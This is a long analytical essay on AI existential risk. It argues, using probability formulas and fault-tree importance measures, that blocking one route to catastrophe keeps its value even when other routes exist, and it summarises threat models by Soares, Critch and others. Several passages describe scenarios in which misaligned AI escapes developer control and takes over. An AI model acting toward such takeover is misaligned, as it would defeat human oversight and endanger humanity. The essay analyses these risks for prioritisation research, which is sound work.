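# What blocking one route to AI catastrophe is worth when the routes are uncertain and unequal

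## Why blocking one route to AI catastrophe can look pointless

Artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, or to a permanent loss of human control over the future, in several ways. Most people who work on these dangers specialise in one. Some work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Others try to keep AI from helping terrorists, or to stop any one government or company from using it to gain too much power. Working on a single danger can look pointless, because preventing it would save nobody if one of the others would destroy everything anyway.

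Each way in which AI could lead to catastrophe is a route. Five routes recur in writing on the subject:

- In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future.
- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm on a huge scale, for instance by designing a pathogen.
- In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting control.
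- War becomes a route when AI sets off a conflict between states, or makes one far more destructive than it would otherwise have been.
- Gradual loss of control happens when people hand economic, political and cultural functions to AI bit by bit, until they can no longer protect their own interests, even though no AI system ever rebels.

The boundaries are rough, and longer lists exist. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) lists about thirty sources of danger, including cheap weapons of mass destruction, the concentration of power among the people who oversee AI, and a slow loss of influence by humans who cannot compete with machines. Dai, who began the list, wanted to stress that AI risk is disjunctive ("this or this or this"), so safety requires that none of the items happen. He also conceded that some entries are causes or subcategories of others. For example,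 the list includes both poor global coordination and the shortage of time for safety work that results from it. Counting entries therefore exaggerates the number of separate routes.

### The objection and its missing premise

As a numbered argument, the worry looks like this:

1. AI could cause catastrophe by several routes.
2. Each route would be enough by itself.
3. Targeted work, meaning work that lowers the probability of one route only, leaves the other routes in place.
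4. So blocking one route changes nothing.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Premise 2 covers what follows if a route runs its course, but not how likely that is. A house may have faulty wiring and a leaking gas pipe, either of which could burn it down. Replacing the wiring still makes the house safer, because the gas may never ignite.

The argument also has to assume that, after people block one route, at least one of the others would be certain to cause catastrophe. A route's stand-alone probability is the chance that it would cause catastrophe if no other route did so first. If misaligned AI takeover were certain and the only other route had a stand-alone probability of 30%, blocking the takeover would raise humanity's chance of survival from zero to 70%. The gain would shrink to five percentage points if the other route's stand-alone probability were 95%, and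 would be zero only if it were 100%.

People often aim the objection at work on any single route, whichever it is, and that general version requires more. If exactly one route is certain, work on the others is indeed futile, but blocking the certain one is the only thing that can help. For every choice of route to be futile, at least two routes must each be certain to cause catastrophe if people blocked the others. That case is strict overdetermination. (Philosophers speak of overdetermination when an event has more than one sufficient cause, as when two bullets, each fatal, strike a man at the same moment.)

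### Soares's argument that ruin is likely and disjunctive

Nate Soares's argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) is easily mistaken for a claim of strict overdetermination. Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) at more than 90% within our lifetimes. He argued that survival is a small target, because many things have to go right together. He was answering people who found his confidence bizarre and assumed he saw catastrophe as the small target. He sorted the things that have to go right into three groups.

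For the world to allow a good outcome, there must be some way to prevent its destruction by deploying an early AGI, and a leading organisation must know of that way and accept it. The organisation also needs time to build and align its system, so it very likely needs either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious. Governments must also not wreck the attempt.

Technical alignment also has to succeed, at least well enough for good people to deploy AI safely. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, their work must add up to a solution, and they must do much of it before they have an AGI to study.

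The remaining conditions apply within the organisations that develop the technology first. Their teams must care about alignment in the right way, and their managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy social and time pressure. Nobody may leak the technology, and no faction may leave and take it with them.

Failure on any of these fronts could mean ruin, hence "disjunctive". Soares called this a toy model. He acknowledged that the conditions are correlated and that some can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. His figure of over 90% deliberately covers only misalignment. He wrote that he could have added possible disasters from misuse, but if humanity had met all the other conditions, he would feel fairly optimistic about the people in charge, and he found the remaining risks "much more moderate and tractable".

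That remark matters a good deal for the objection, because Soares listed conditions for success, not routes to catastrophe. The failures of those conditions are different ways humanity could fail to block one route, misaligned AI takeover. Similarly, a vaccination campaign can fail because nobody finds a vaccine, because factories cannot make enough of it, or because people refuse to take it, but a country where all three failures are likely still faces only one disease.

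His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that several routes are each certain to lead to catastrophe. If anything, it suggests that one route carries nearly all the risk and that the others are manageable once that one is closed. But Soares's optimism about misuse applies to a world that has met all of his conditions, including careful teams and a tolerable political situation. The odds might be much worse in a world that had solved only the technical problem, and had solved it during a reckless race.

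The sense of futility does return for the individual conditions needed to block a route. If each of his conditions is likely to fail, then fixing one, such as managers' ability to recognise fake solutions, helps little until others improve too. That gives anyone working against misaligned takeover a reason to address the weakest conditions together, but it doesn't show that blocking the route would be worthless.

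Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI published and Soares mostly agrees with, is a longer list of the same type. It gives reasons why AGI would not be survivable on anything like the current path. Yudkowsky claimed only that humanity is not on course to solve these problems in time, on the first critical try, not that they are impossible to solve in principle.

Readers also questioned whether even this one route is as certain as Soares believes. A commenter on his essay pointed out that his argument assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would inevitably defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended this assumption by arguing that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and that far greater ability is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human study of Go after about 72 hours of playing against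 itself. But Go has fixed rules and a perfect simulator, and Bensinger himself called the example a strong hint rather than proof.

Soares has not moderated his view since. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. A month later, RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reported that he thought a child born today was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

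### Why the form of the argument settles nothing

"Humanity survives only if A, B and C all go right" and "humanity perishes if A, B or C goes wrong" are the same claim, worded first as a conjunction and then as a disjunction. The first wording makes survival sound fragile and the second makes ruin sound overdetermined, but neither shows how likely A, B and C are.

Suppose survival requires ten conditions to be met, and assume for simplicity that they are independent. If each has a 99% chance of being met, humanity survives with a probability of about 90%. At 90% each, the probability falls to 35%, and at 80% each, to 11%. The result depends on the probability of each condition as well as the number of conditions. Similarly, ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 1% chance each add up to a total risk of less than 10%, even if the list looks alarming.

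The number of conditions also means little, since an author can split one condition into five or merge five into one without changing the risk. Some conditions on a long list may already be nearly met. Soares required that people be working on technical alignment and that their work feed into AGI development. Leading AI companies now have alignment teams, so this condition should reduce the chance of survival only slightly, regardless of how good the teams' work is.

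Whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive can depend on whether we consider one project or many. For a single AI project to cause a takeover, its system must have dangerous goals, escape its developers' control and be strong enough to win. This is a conjunction, and it may be improbable. Across many projects the risk becomes a disjunction, because any one of them could cause a takeover. If ten independent projects each carry a 5% risk, the total risk is about 40%. Two people may therefore agree on every probability while one calls AI risk conjunctive and the other calls it disjunctive.

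### The objection from people who hold it

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, argues that researchers might, with luck, solve one major post-alignment problem in time but are extremely unlikely to solve them all. These are the existential problems that would remain after somebody solved alignment, such as misuse, malevolent actors, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. A mistake on even one of them could make the future catastrophic, while most research addresses only one. Some resemble philosophical questions on which three centuries of thought have produced little, and transformative AI may be less than a decade away.

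The essay concludes that effort should move to general work, which reduces the risk from several routes at once. It favors a pause in frontier AI development, despite doubts about whether a pause is achievable. This is a serious case for a different mix of work, but it doesn't establish strict overdetermination, because a problem that could ruin the future won't necessarily do so. A commenter also disputed premise 3, arguing that if these problems are tractable for humans, they should be tractable for human-level AI systems, so success at alignment would help with the rest.

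Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on safety for more than a decade, estimated the risk from two routes in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He added a further 50% for what he calls industrial dehumanization, a version of gradual loss of control. In this scenario, mining, construction, manufacturing and freight come to serve only machines, while the industries that serve only people, such as agriculture and healthcare, decline. Humanity then dies out through pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict. Critch argued that obedient AI does not prevent this, because some of the humans giving the orders would accept the end of humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process.

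In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, Critch explained that the 50% counts only futures in which no loss-of-control event occurs, so it does not overlap with the 35%. About three quarters of the 65% of futures that avoid loss of control therefore still end in extinction. If someone blocked loss of control and the rescued futures then faced the same odds, survival would rise from 15% to about 23%, a gain of eight points from closing a route to which Critch assigns 35%. Blocking industrial dehumanization alone would raise survival from 15% to 65%. This is about as strong as the objection gets with actual numbers, and even here blocking loss of control is worth something. Critch still spent a day or more each week working on it.

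Readers also disputed his second figure. One thought technology advanced enough for such an economy would let somebody kill everyone quickly, so slow displacement would rarely be the cause. Another pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shares much of Critch's concern. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), he argued that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked, and he put the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70–80%. Yet he called ordinary research on loss of control "massively underinvested in". He also admitted that humans might keep a small income from the machine economy indefinitely, so he seems to consider the slow route likely but not certain.

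In 2020, Dai debated how much credence such routes deserve with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in the comments on Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Dai held that the arguments for AI risk are highly disjunctive, meaning that any one of them could be enough, and that many survive even if AI systems try to do what their operators want. Ngo asked whether Dai had imagined each argument in a world where the others were false. Dai replied that he had written many of them for exactly that situation, and Ngo withdrew the question. But Ngo kept his main objection, that most of the arguments had never received careful criticism and gained credibility from the few that had. The underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. Dai assumes that anything smarter than humans is dangerous until people know exactly what they are doing, while Ngo expects whoever proposes a way for the world to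 end to argue for it in detail.

Estimates of the risk from each route vary widely. *Alignment is not all you need* treats misalignment as the hard problem and most misuse threats as ones that existing interventions can handle. But some researchers now think alignment is mostly solved. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The value of blocking any one route depends on how likely the others are to cause catastrophe once it is blocked, and on how unequal the routes are.

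## What blocking a route is worth when routes are independent

The simplest way to combine several routes is to treat them as independent, so that learning how one would turn out would not change the estimates for the others. Real routes are not quite independent, because a reckless race between AI companies, for example, would make several of them more likely at once. But under independence, we can calculate what blocking a route is worth using only the routes' stand-alone probabilities, and the result is a useful baseline for more complicated cases.

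### The removal formula

Write p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ for the stand-alone probabilities of n routes. Humanity survives only if every route fails to produce a catastrophe. Route 1 fails with probability 1 − p₁, route 2 with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. Because the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these numbers. The total risk R is the chance that at least one route causes catastrophe, so

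R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Now pick one route, with stand-alone probability p, and let Q be the chance of surviving all the others. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − p)Q. Blocking the route sets p to zero, which leaves a residual risk of 1 − Q. The removal value is the difference between the two:

removal value = Q − (1 − p)Q = p × Q

Blocking a route saves humanity in exactly those futures where that route would have caused a catastrophe and none of the others would. If two or more routes would have caused a catastrophe, blocking one of them still leaves another that would.

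The removal value is a product, so it is zero only if the route had no chance of causing a catastrophe (p = 0) or some other route is certain to cause one (Q = 0). The argument for futility tacitly assumes the second case.

Uncertainty about the other routes makes the removal value positive, but not necessarily large. Blocking one route removes most of the total risk only if that route is dominant, meaning it carries far more of the risk than any other.

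The other routes enter the formula only through the combined chance of surviving them, so it doesn't matter how finely they are divided. But splitting the route a project aims to block does matter, because closing only one version of misaligned AI takeover leaves the others open.

### One large route and two small ones

If three routes have stand-alone probabilities of 30%, 5% and 5%, humanity survives all three with a probability of 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 63.2%, so the total risk is 36.8%. Blocking the 30% route reduces the total risk to 9.75%. The table compares this with blocking the small routes, and with a world where three routes of 14.2% each produce the same total risk of 36.8%.

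| What people block | Residual risk | Removal value (percentage points) | Fraction of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% route | 9.75% | 27.1 | 73.5% |
| One 5% route | 33.5% | 3.3 | 9.0% |
| Both 5% routes | 30.0% | 6.8 | 18.5% |
| One of three equal routes | 26.4% | 10.5 | 28.4% |

Every row has the same total risk and the same number of routes. No route is certain in either world, so blocking any of them is worth something. But blocking the best route is worth 27.1 points in the uneven world and only 10.5 in the even one.

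The fractions of the risk removed by blocking each route separately add up to less than 100%. In the uneven world they total about 91.6% (73.5% plus twice 9.0%). The remaining 8.4% of the risk, about 3.1 percentage points, comes from futures where at least two routes would have succeeded. These futures are overdetermined in the way the objection describes. They exist in any world with more than one possible route, but they are a small part of the risk here. With three equal routes they make up about 15% of it.

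If the 30% route consists of two independent and equally likely versions, each has a stand-alone probability of 16.3%. Blocking one of them is worth 12.3 percentage points, less than half of the 27.1 points for blocking both. A dominant route may therefore look much less dominant when we count only the part that a particular project would block.

### When survival is already unlikely

If two independent routes each have a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving. Blocking one route lowers the total risk only from 99% to 90%, but it raises the chance of survival tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

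Both descriptions are correct, but the tenfold rise doesn't depend on the other route. Blocking a route with stand-alone probability p always multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − p), so blocking a 90% route multiplies it by ten. If the second route has a stand-alone probability of 30% instead of 90%, survival rises from 7% to 70%, a gain of 63 percentage points instead of nine. Someone who cares about the chance that humanity has a future should count percentage points, because each point adds the same amount to that chance, whatever the starting level.

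Which route is blocked also matters far more in the 90% and 30% case. Blocking the smaller route raises the chance of survival only from 7% to 10%, while blocking the larger one raises it to 70%. The second gain is 21 times the first, although the larger route is only three times as likely as the smaller one.

Suppose two teams work at the same time on the case with two 90% routes, each trying to block a different one. Blocking either route alone raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by nine points, but blocking both raises it by 99. The separate gains add up to only 18 points. The other 81 depend on both projects succeeding, so neither team can claim them alone. Under strict overdetermination, the whole benefit depends on both succeeding, because blocking only one route saves no one.

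Anyone working on one route should estimate how risky the other routes will be after other people have worked on them. Suppose there are two routes, each with a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe. One team can close the first, and it expects other teams to reduce the second to 30%. Closing the first route then lowers the total chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points. A pessimist who ignores the other teams' work would estimate only nine points.

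### Cutting a route by a fraction or by percentage points

Few projects could block a whole route, but most would lower its probability somewhat. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) distinguishes relative from absolute reductions. A relative reduction of 20% takes a risk from 10% to 8%, while an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points takes one from 30% to 10%. The advantage of working on the larger route depends heavily on whether a budget buys a relative or an absolute reduction.

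If the work cuts a route's probability by a given fraction, the gain is the same fraction of that route's removal value. Cutting the probability of the 30% route in the example by a tenth adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, and doing the same for a 5% route adds about 0.33. The first gain is 8.1 times the second, although the larger route is only six times as likely.

The extra comes from the odds. The odds of a route are its probability divided by the probability that it fails, p/(1 − p). Since Q equals the chance of surviving everything divided by 1 − p, the removal value can also take this form:

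removal value = (1 − R) × p/(1 − p)

The factor 1 − R is the same for every route, so the ratio between the values of removing two routes equals the ratio of their odds. In the example, the odds are 0.30/0.70 and 0.05/0.95, so removing the likelier route is worth 8.1 times as much. Odds are nearly equal to probabilities when the probabilities are low but grow much faster as they rise, which is why removing a 90% route is worth 21 times as much as removing a 30% route.

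If the work instead cuts a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is that number times Q. Lowering the 30% route to 29% adds 0.90 points to the chance of survival, and lowering a 5% route to 4% adds 0.67. The larger route's advantage shrinks to 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. Some advantage remains because a person saved from the large danger has only small ones left to face, while a person saved from a small danger still faces the large one.

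This remaining advantage depends on how high the risks are. For routes with risks of 10% and 1%, the ratio is 0.99/0.90, an advantage of only 10%. If every risk is close to zero, the advantage almost disappears, and reductions in different risks add up. Toby Ord noted this in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. When a reader raised the same point, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, who study how people divide money among such risks, acknowledged that Ord had made it.

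Ord's estimates are low enough that the correction is minor. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) recorded his figures for this century as a one in six chance of existential catastrophe overall, 10% from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. If the last two figures are stand-alone probabilities, AI is 3 times as likely a cause as engineered pandemics and has 3.2 times the odds. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is then worth about 7% more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point. These corrections would be too large to ignore for someone who thinks the total risk is closer to 90%.

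It seems more realistic to assume that progress cuts a route's risk by a fixed proportion than by a fixed number of percentage points. Going from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the risk, while going from 30% to 29% removes a thirtieth, so assuming fixed points demands more of work on small routes. If a new monitoring method catches one dangerous system in ten, we would expect it to prevent about a tenth of the catastrophes from that route, however many there would have been.

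But a route may be likely because it is hard to prevent, and then the same money would reduce its probability by a smaller fraction. Halving one of the 5% routes in the example adds 1.7 points to the chance of survival. Cutting the 30% route by 6.1% of its value, to about 28.2%, would add as much. The larger route is therefore the better target unless it is more than about eight times as hard to reduce by a given fraction.

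The removal formula does not measure how hard a route is to reduce. *A Critique of The Precipice* describes how Ord chose among existential risks by their importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how readily extra effort makes progress) and neglectedness (how little effort others already make). The removal value covers only importance, but the best way to divide a budget depends on all three.

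### From a forecaster's share to a removal value

A forecaster may give a total risk and the share of it that comes from each route, without giving stand-alone probabilities. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 50% and attributes 80% of it to misaligned AI takeover. If the routes are independent, blocking takeover would remove at most 80% of the total risk. The minimum it could remove is somewhat lower, and for a very pessimistic forecaster it is much lower.

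Let s be the route's share of the total risk R, so that the forecaster attributes a probability of sR to it. The stand-alone probability p is the probability that the route would cause catastrophe if nothing else did so first. It is the sum of two parts. The first is the probability that only this route would succeed, which is the removal value. The second is the probability that this route and at least one other would succeed.

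Any sensible forecaster attributes to the route all the futures where it alone would succeed, and none of those where it would fail. The only freedom lies in the overlap, where the forecaster has to decide which route would get there first. It follows that

removal value ≤ sR ≤ p

Dividing the left-hand inequality by R gives the upper end: the fraction of risk removed cannot exceed s.

The lower end comes from the right-hand inequality. The removal value equals (1 − R) × p/(1 − p), which gets larger as p gets larger, and p is at least sR. Putting sR in place of p therefore gives the smallest removal value consistent with the forecast, (1 − R) × sR/(1 − sR). Dividing by R completes the proof:

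s(1 − R)/(1 − sR) ≤ fraction of risk removed ≤ s

For a route with a share of 80%, the range looks like this:

| Total risk | Least fraction removed | Greatest fraction removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 80% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 10% to 17% |
| 90% | 29% | 80% | 18% to 64% |
| 99% | 4% | 80% | 20% to 95% |

When a route has an 80% share of the risk and the total risk is 10%, the share is almost as informative as the removal value. At a total risk of 50%, blocking the route still removes at least two thirds of the danger. At 99%, blocking it could remove anything from almost none of the risk to most of it. When the total risk is close to certainty, a dominant share is not enough to show that blocking the route would help much, because a second route may be nearly certain too.

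Where a forecast falls in the range depends on timing. The fraction removed is lowest if the route always strikes before the others, because its share then includes every future in the overlap, and in those futures another route would cause catastrophe anyway. The fraction is highest if the route always strikes last, because its share then contains only futures in which no other route has caused catastrophe.

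Andrew Critch's figures of 35% for loss of control and a further 50% for industrial dehumanization show that blocking a route can remove either much less than its share of the risk or all of it. Loss of control makes up 41% of the 85% total. But Critch counts futures in which both routes would lead to catastrophe under loss of control, so if the routes are independent, blocking it removes only about 9.5% of the total risk. Blocking industrial dehumanization removes its full share of 59%.

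In the example with routes of 30%, 5% and 5%, timing has little effect on the large route's share because the other routes are so small. If each route that would succeed is equally likely to come first, a forecaster should give the large route a share of about 77%. That share would be 81% if the large route always came first and 73.5% if it always came last. Blocking it removes 73.5% of the risk in all three cases.

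A forecaster can therefore make a share usable by also estimating the risk that would remain with the route blocked. Nobody then has to make assumptions about timing, or even about independence.

### The same quantities in engineering

Engineers have long had to decide which part of a machine to improve first. In fault-tree analysis, they diagram how failures of individual parts combine to cause an accident, called the top event. Independent routes to catastrophe correspond to the simplest diagram, in which any one failure is enough to cause the top event. Engineers also call this arrangement a series structure, because the system works only if every component does.

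Marvin Rausand's *Component Importance*, a set of slides for his textbook on system reliability, defines several measures of how much a component matters. Four of them apply directly to routes. Rausand warns that definitions of these measures vary across the literature, so the table uses his.

| Measure | Meaning for independent routes | The 30% route | A 5% route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's measure | Chance of surviving all the other routes (Q) | 90% | 67% |
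| Improvement potential | Removal value (p × Q) | 27.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Criticality importance | Fraction of total risk removed | 73.5% | 9.0% |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Stand-alone probability divided by total risk (p/R) | 81% | 14% |

Birnbaum's measure (1969) is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one component improves. It is the right measure when progress comes in fixed percentage points. Rausand shows that it is also the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the others are in a state where the system fails if and only if this component does. It does not depend on the component's own reliability. It would give fairly similar numbers for a 30% route and a 5% one, so someone who used it to choose among routes might wrongly conclude that blocking either would help about equally.

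Criticality importance and Fussell–Vesely importance are easy to confuse. Rausand notes that they give similar results, which is true for routes with low probabilities. Fussell–Vesely importance is roughly the probability that a component had failed, given that the system has failed. It counts the component even if another failure would have caused the accident anyway. Criticality importance counts only accidents that would not have happened if the component had worked. If two routes each have a probability of 90%, Fussell–Vesely importance is 91% for each, but blocking either one removes only 9% of the risk.

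A forecaster's share for a route lies between its criticality importance and its Fussell–Vesely importance, which are the lower and upper bounds from the previous section. In the example, criticality importance adds up to 91.6% over the three routes and Fussell–Vesely importance to about 109%. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a forecaster must divide the overlap in some way.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the removal value "risk reduction worth", in its absolute form. Analysts usually calculate it by setting the probability of one failure to zero and recalculating the probability of the top event with everything else unchanged. The handbook also defines "risk achievement worth", which is the increase in risk if a failure is certain to happen. This increase is the same for every independent route to catastrophe, because making any one of them certain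 raises the total risk to 100%. In the example, it is 63.2 percentage points.

According to the handbook, Birnbaum's measure is the sum of the two. For the 30% route, 27.1 and 63.2 add up to 90.3 points, and for a 5% route, 3.3 and 63.2 add up to 66.5. Most of the measure is the 63.2 points that all the routes share, which is another way to see why the larger route has so small an advantage when each route is reduced by a fixed number of percentage points.

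NASA also reports that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of the top event. Events often differed in importance by orders of magnitude, so analysts could usually identify the main contributors without precise data.

That makes it unsurprising if one route to AI catastrophe dominates, but it is weak evidence that one does. A basic event in NASA's trees can be as small as the leak of a single burst disk in one of the Space Shuttle's power units, and a tree may have a great many such events, whereas the routes to AI catastrophe are a handful of broad categories. NASA's analysts could also draw on test results and failure records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count.

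Still, a relative comparison can stay accurate despite errors that would make an absolute one badly wrong. If every probability in the example is twice as high, at 60%, 10% and 10%, the total risk rises from 36.8% to 67.6%, but blocking the large route still removes 72% of it. If every probability is half as high, blocking it removes 74%. People whose estimates for each route differ by a factor of four could therefore agree almost exactly on the fraction of the total risk that blocking the large route would remove.

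An error only in the estimates for the small routes matters more. If each of them has a probability of 20% instead of 5%, blocking the 30% route removes only 35% of the total risk. The case for concentrating on a dominant route therefore depends at least as much on being confident that the other routes are small as on being confident that the dominant one is large.

Rausand's slides also cover parallel structures, in which the system fails only if all its components fail. This structure fits a single route with several independent safeguards, if each would be enough alone to block it. If one safeguard fails 60% of the time and another 50%, the route stays open 30% of the time. Making either safeguard perfect would close the route, so both have the same improvement potential.

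Nate Soares's conditions for avoiding a misaligned takeover are closer to a series structure, because most of them have to hold at the same time. Under conditions like his, blocking the route takes many successes. Blocking it is worth the same in both cases, but the effort required differs.

Rausand cautions that Birnbaum's measure, when defined as a rate of change in this way, requires independent components. Neither the measure nor the removal formula can be used when one cause can make several components fail together.

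### Background risk and the value of surviving

Raising the chance of survival by a percentage point is worth more if the survivors have a long future ahead. Thorstad used this point to criticise a cost-effectiveness model that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They modelled a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. Under one of their three methods of estimating the biological risk, the programme would cost between $18 and $50 per year of human life saved.

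Thorstad objected that the model leaves out background risk, the other existential risks that could end this long future. He calculated that if the total risk is 20% per century, the same programme costs between $7,100 and $20,000 per life-year, about 400 times as much. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost falls back to between $18 and $50. He put the cost of the best global health programmes at around $100 per life-year.

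These figures hold only if the programme keeps biological risk lower in every century to come. Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risk in distant centuries. If the reduction lasts only the present century, the cost per life-year is $35,000 to $100,000 at a total risk of 20%, and $1,800 to $5,000 at 1%.

Most of the effect of background risk in Thorstad's model has a different source from the effect of the other routes in the removal formula. With a 20% chance of catastrophe from the other routes, Q is 80%, so blocking a route loses only a fifth of its value, far less than a factor of 400. Thorstad's model also contains no overlap, because he assumed for simplicity that biological and other catastrophes never happen in the same century.

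The effect is large because the risk recurs every century. At 20% per century, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average, instead of the ten thousand in the original model. Preventing one catastrophe therefore saves a few centuries of human life instead of a million years.

Whether this applies to AI depends on what happens after humanity survives its arrival. If the danger is limited to that transition and the risk then stays permanently low, survivors have a long future and the discount is small. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and largely sets it aside in the paper. If the risk stays high century after century, raising the chance of survival by a point is worth much less. But the discount would be the same for every route people might block this century, so it could make AI safety a worse investment than malaria nets without changing which route to AI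 catastrophe is the best target.

In Thorstad's model, the advantage of closing the dominant route over a smaller one would be even greater if the closure were permanent. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century, with 16 percentage points from one route and 2 from each of two others. Permanently closing a small route lowers the risk to 18% per century and extends humanity's expected survival from 4 centuries to about 4.6. Closing the large one lowers the risk to 4% and extends expected survival to 24 centuries. This adds 36 times as much expected survival as closing a small route, although the large route is only eight times as likely.

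## What changes when routes are linked or differ in harm

The removal formula assumes that the routes to AI catastrophe are independent, but they affect one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes several links. People who misuse AI can make a system misaligned by corrupting its training, and economic or political pressure can worsen misalignment by rewarding rushed deployment. Other conditions, which the paper calls risk amplifiers, make every kind of AI risk more likely.

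### How often the routes coincide

Suppose two routes have stand-alone probabilities of 30% and 10%. The value of blocking one depends on how often both would have led to catastrophe in the same future.

| When the 10% route would succeed | Total risk | Value of blocking the 30% route | Value of blocking the 10% route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the 30% route would fail | 40% | 30 points | 10 points |
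| Independently of the 30% route | 37% | 27 points | 7 points |
| Only where the 30% route would succeed too | 30% | 20 points | 0 points |

Blocking the larger route leaves a residual risk of 10% in every row. The link changes only the total risk beforehand.

In the last row, blocking the 10% route saves nobody, even though the other route is far from certain. This is because the other route always succeeds in the futures where the 10% route would have, which could not happen if the two were independent. Likewise, if two 30% routes always coincided, blocking either one alone would achieve nothing, even though humanity had a 70% chance of surviving both.

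This problem has a limited effect on a dominant route, because the other routes are too unlikely to coincide with it in most of the futures where it occurs. In the earlier example with routes of 30%, 5% and 5%, the small routes can coincide with the large one in at most 10% of futures. Blocking the large route is therefore worth between 20 and 30 percentage points, however the three are linked. With three equal routes of 14.2%, blocking one could be worth anywhere from zero to 14.2 points.

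### A shared cause behind many failures

Routes can coincide because they share a cause. Soares thought that his conditions for surviving AGI were linked mainly by humanity's general competence. A civilisation that can meet one condition is more likely to meet the others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of its chances of meeting each one.

Suppose survival requires ten conditions. There is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each condition. Otherwise it has a 50% chance of meeting each one. Averaged over both cases, each condition has a 54.5% chance of being met, and multiplying ten such chances gives a survival probability of 0.2%. The correct answer is 6.1%, about 26 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the competent case.

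Soares drew little comfort from this. He thought humanity was deep in a "competence-hole", and cited the US government's ban on private COVID testing as an example. He also suspected that people imagine competence in whichever field they know least, so technical researchers who see that their own field is in a bad state assume that policymakers are coping, and policymakers make the same assumption about technical researchers.

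In the ten-condition example, guaranteeing one condition adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, while raising the chance that humanity is competent from 10% to 20% adds 6. A shared cause makes fixing any one condition less valuable, but working on the cause itself would improve all the conditions at once.

### Partial belief in overdetermination

Uncertainty about how dangerous the world is links routes in the same way. Suppose someone gives half their credence to a world where each of three routes has a stand-alone probability of 99%, and half to the milder world where the probabilities are 30%, 5% and 5%. Blocking the first route adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of survival in the dangerous world and 27.1 points in the milder one. The average gain is 13.5 points, almost all of it from the milder world.

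The formula for independent routes gives the wrong result when applied to each route's average probability (64.5%, 52% and 52%), because the routes are all very likely in one world and much less likely in the other.

| | Calculating each world separately | Averaging the routes first |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 68% | 92% |
| Value of blocking the first route | 13.5 points | 14.9 points |
| Value of blocking either other route | 1.7 points | 8.9 points |

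The shortcut comes close to the right value for the first route only by luck, and it overstates the value of blocking either of the others about fivefold. Someone who used it would think blocking the first route was less than twice as valuable as blocking the second, when it is about eight times as valuable.

Partly believing that catastrophe is overdetermined therefore scales down the value of blocking a route but doesn't eliminate it. At 90% credence in the dangerous world, blocking the first route is still worth 2.7 points. The ranking of the targets stays the same, since the dangerous world contributes almost nothing to the value of any of them.

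This suggests planning mainly for worlds in which the work could make a difference. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) makes the related point that the value of averting a catastrophe depends on the kind of world that would have suffered it. If some worlds are prone to violence and others are not, preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves the violent ones, while deflecting an asteroid saves an average world. Similarly, preventing a misaligned AI takeover would mostly rescue worlds careless enough to be heading for one, and these may be more likely than average to suffer some other disaster. In the last row of the first table, a third of the futures rescued from the 30% route are lost to the other one.

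Lukas Gloor, commenting on Trammell's essay, suggested that alignment research has the most impact in worlds where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. He added that this research becomes more valuable when combined with efforts to build coalitions of safety-minded teams, because in those worlds somebody else might still build misaligned AI. But he found it a bit fishy to imagine only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive, and he was not sure this kind of reasoning had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

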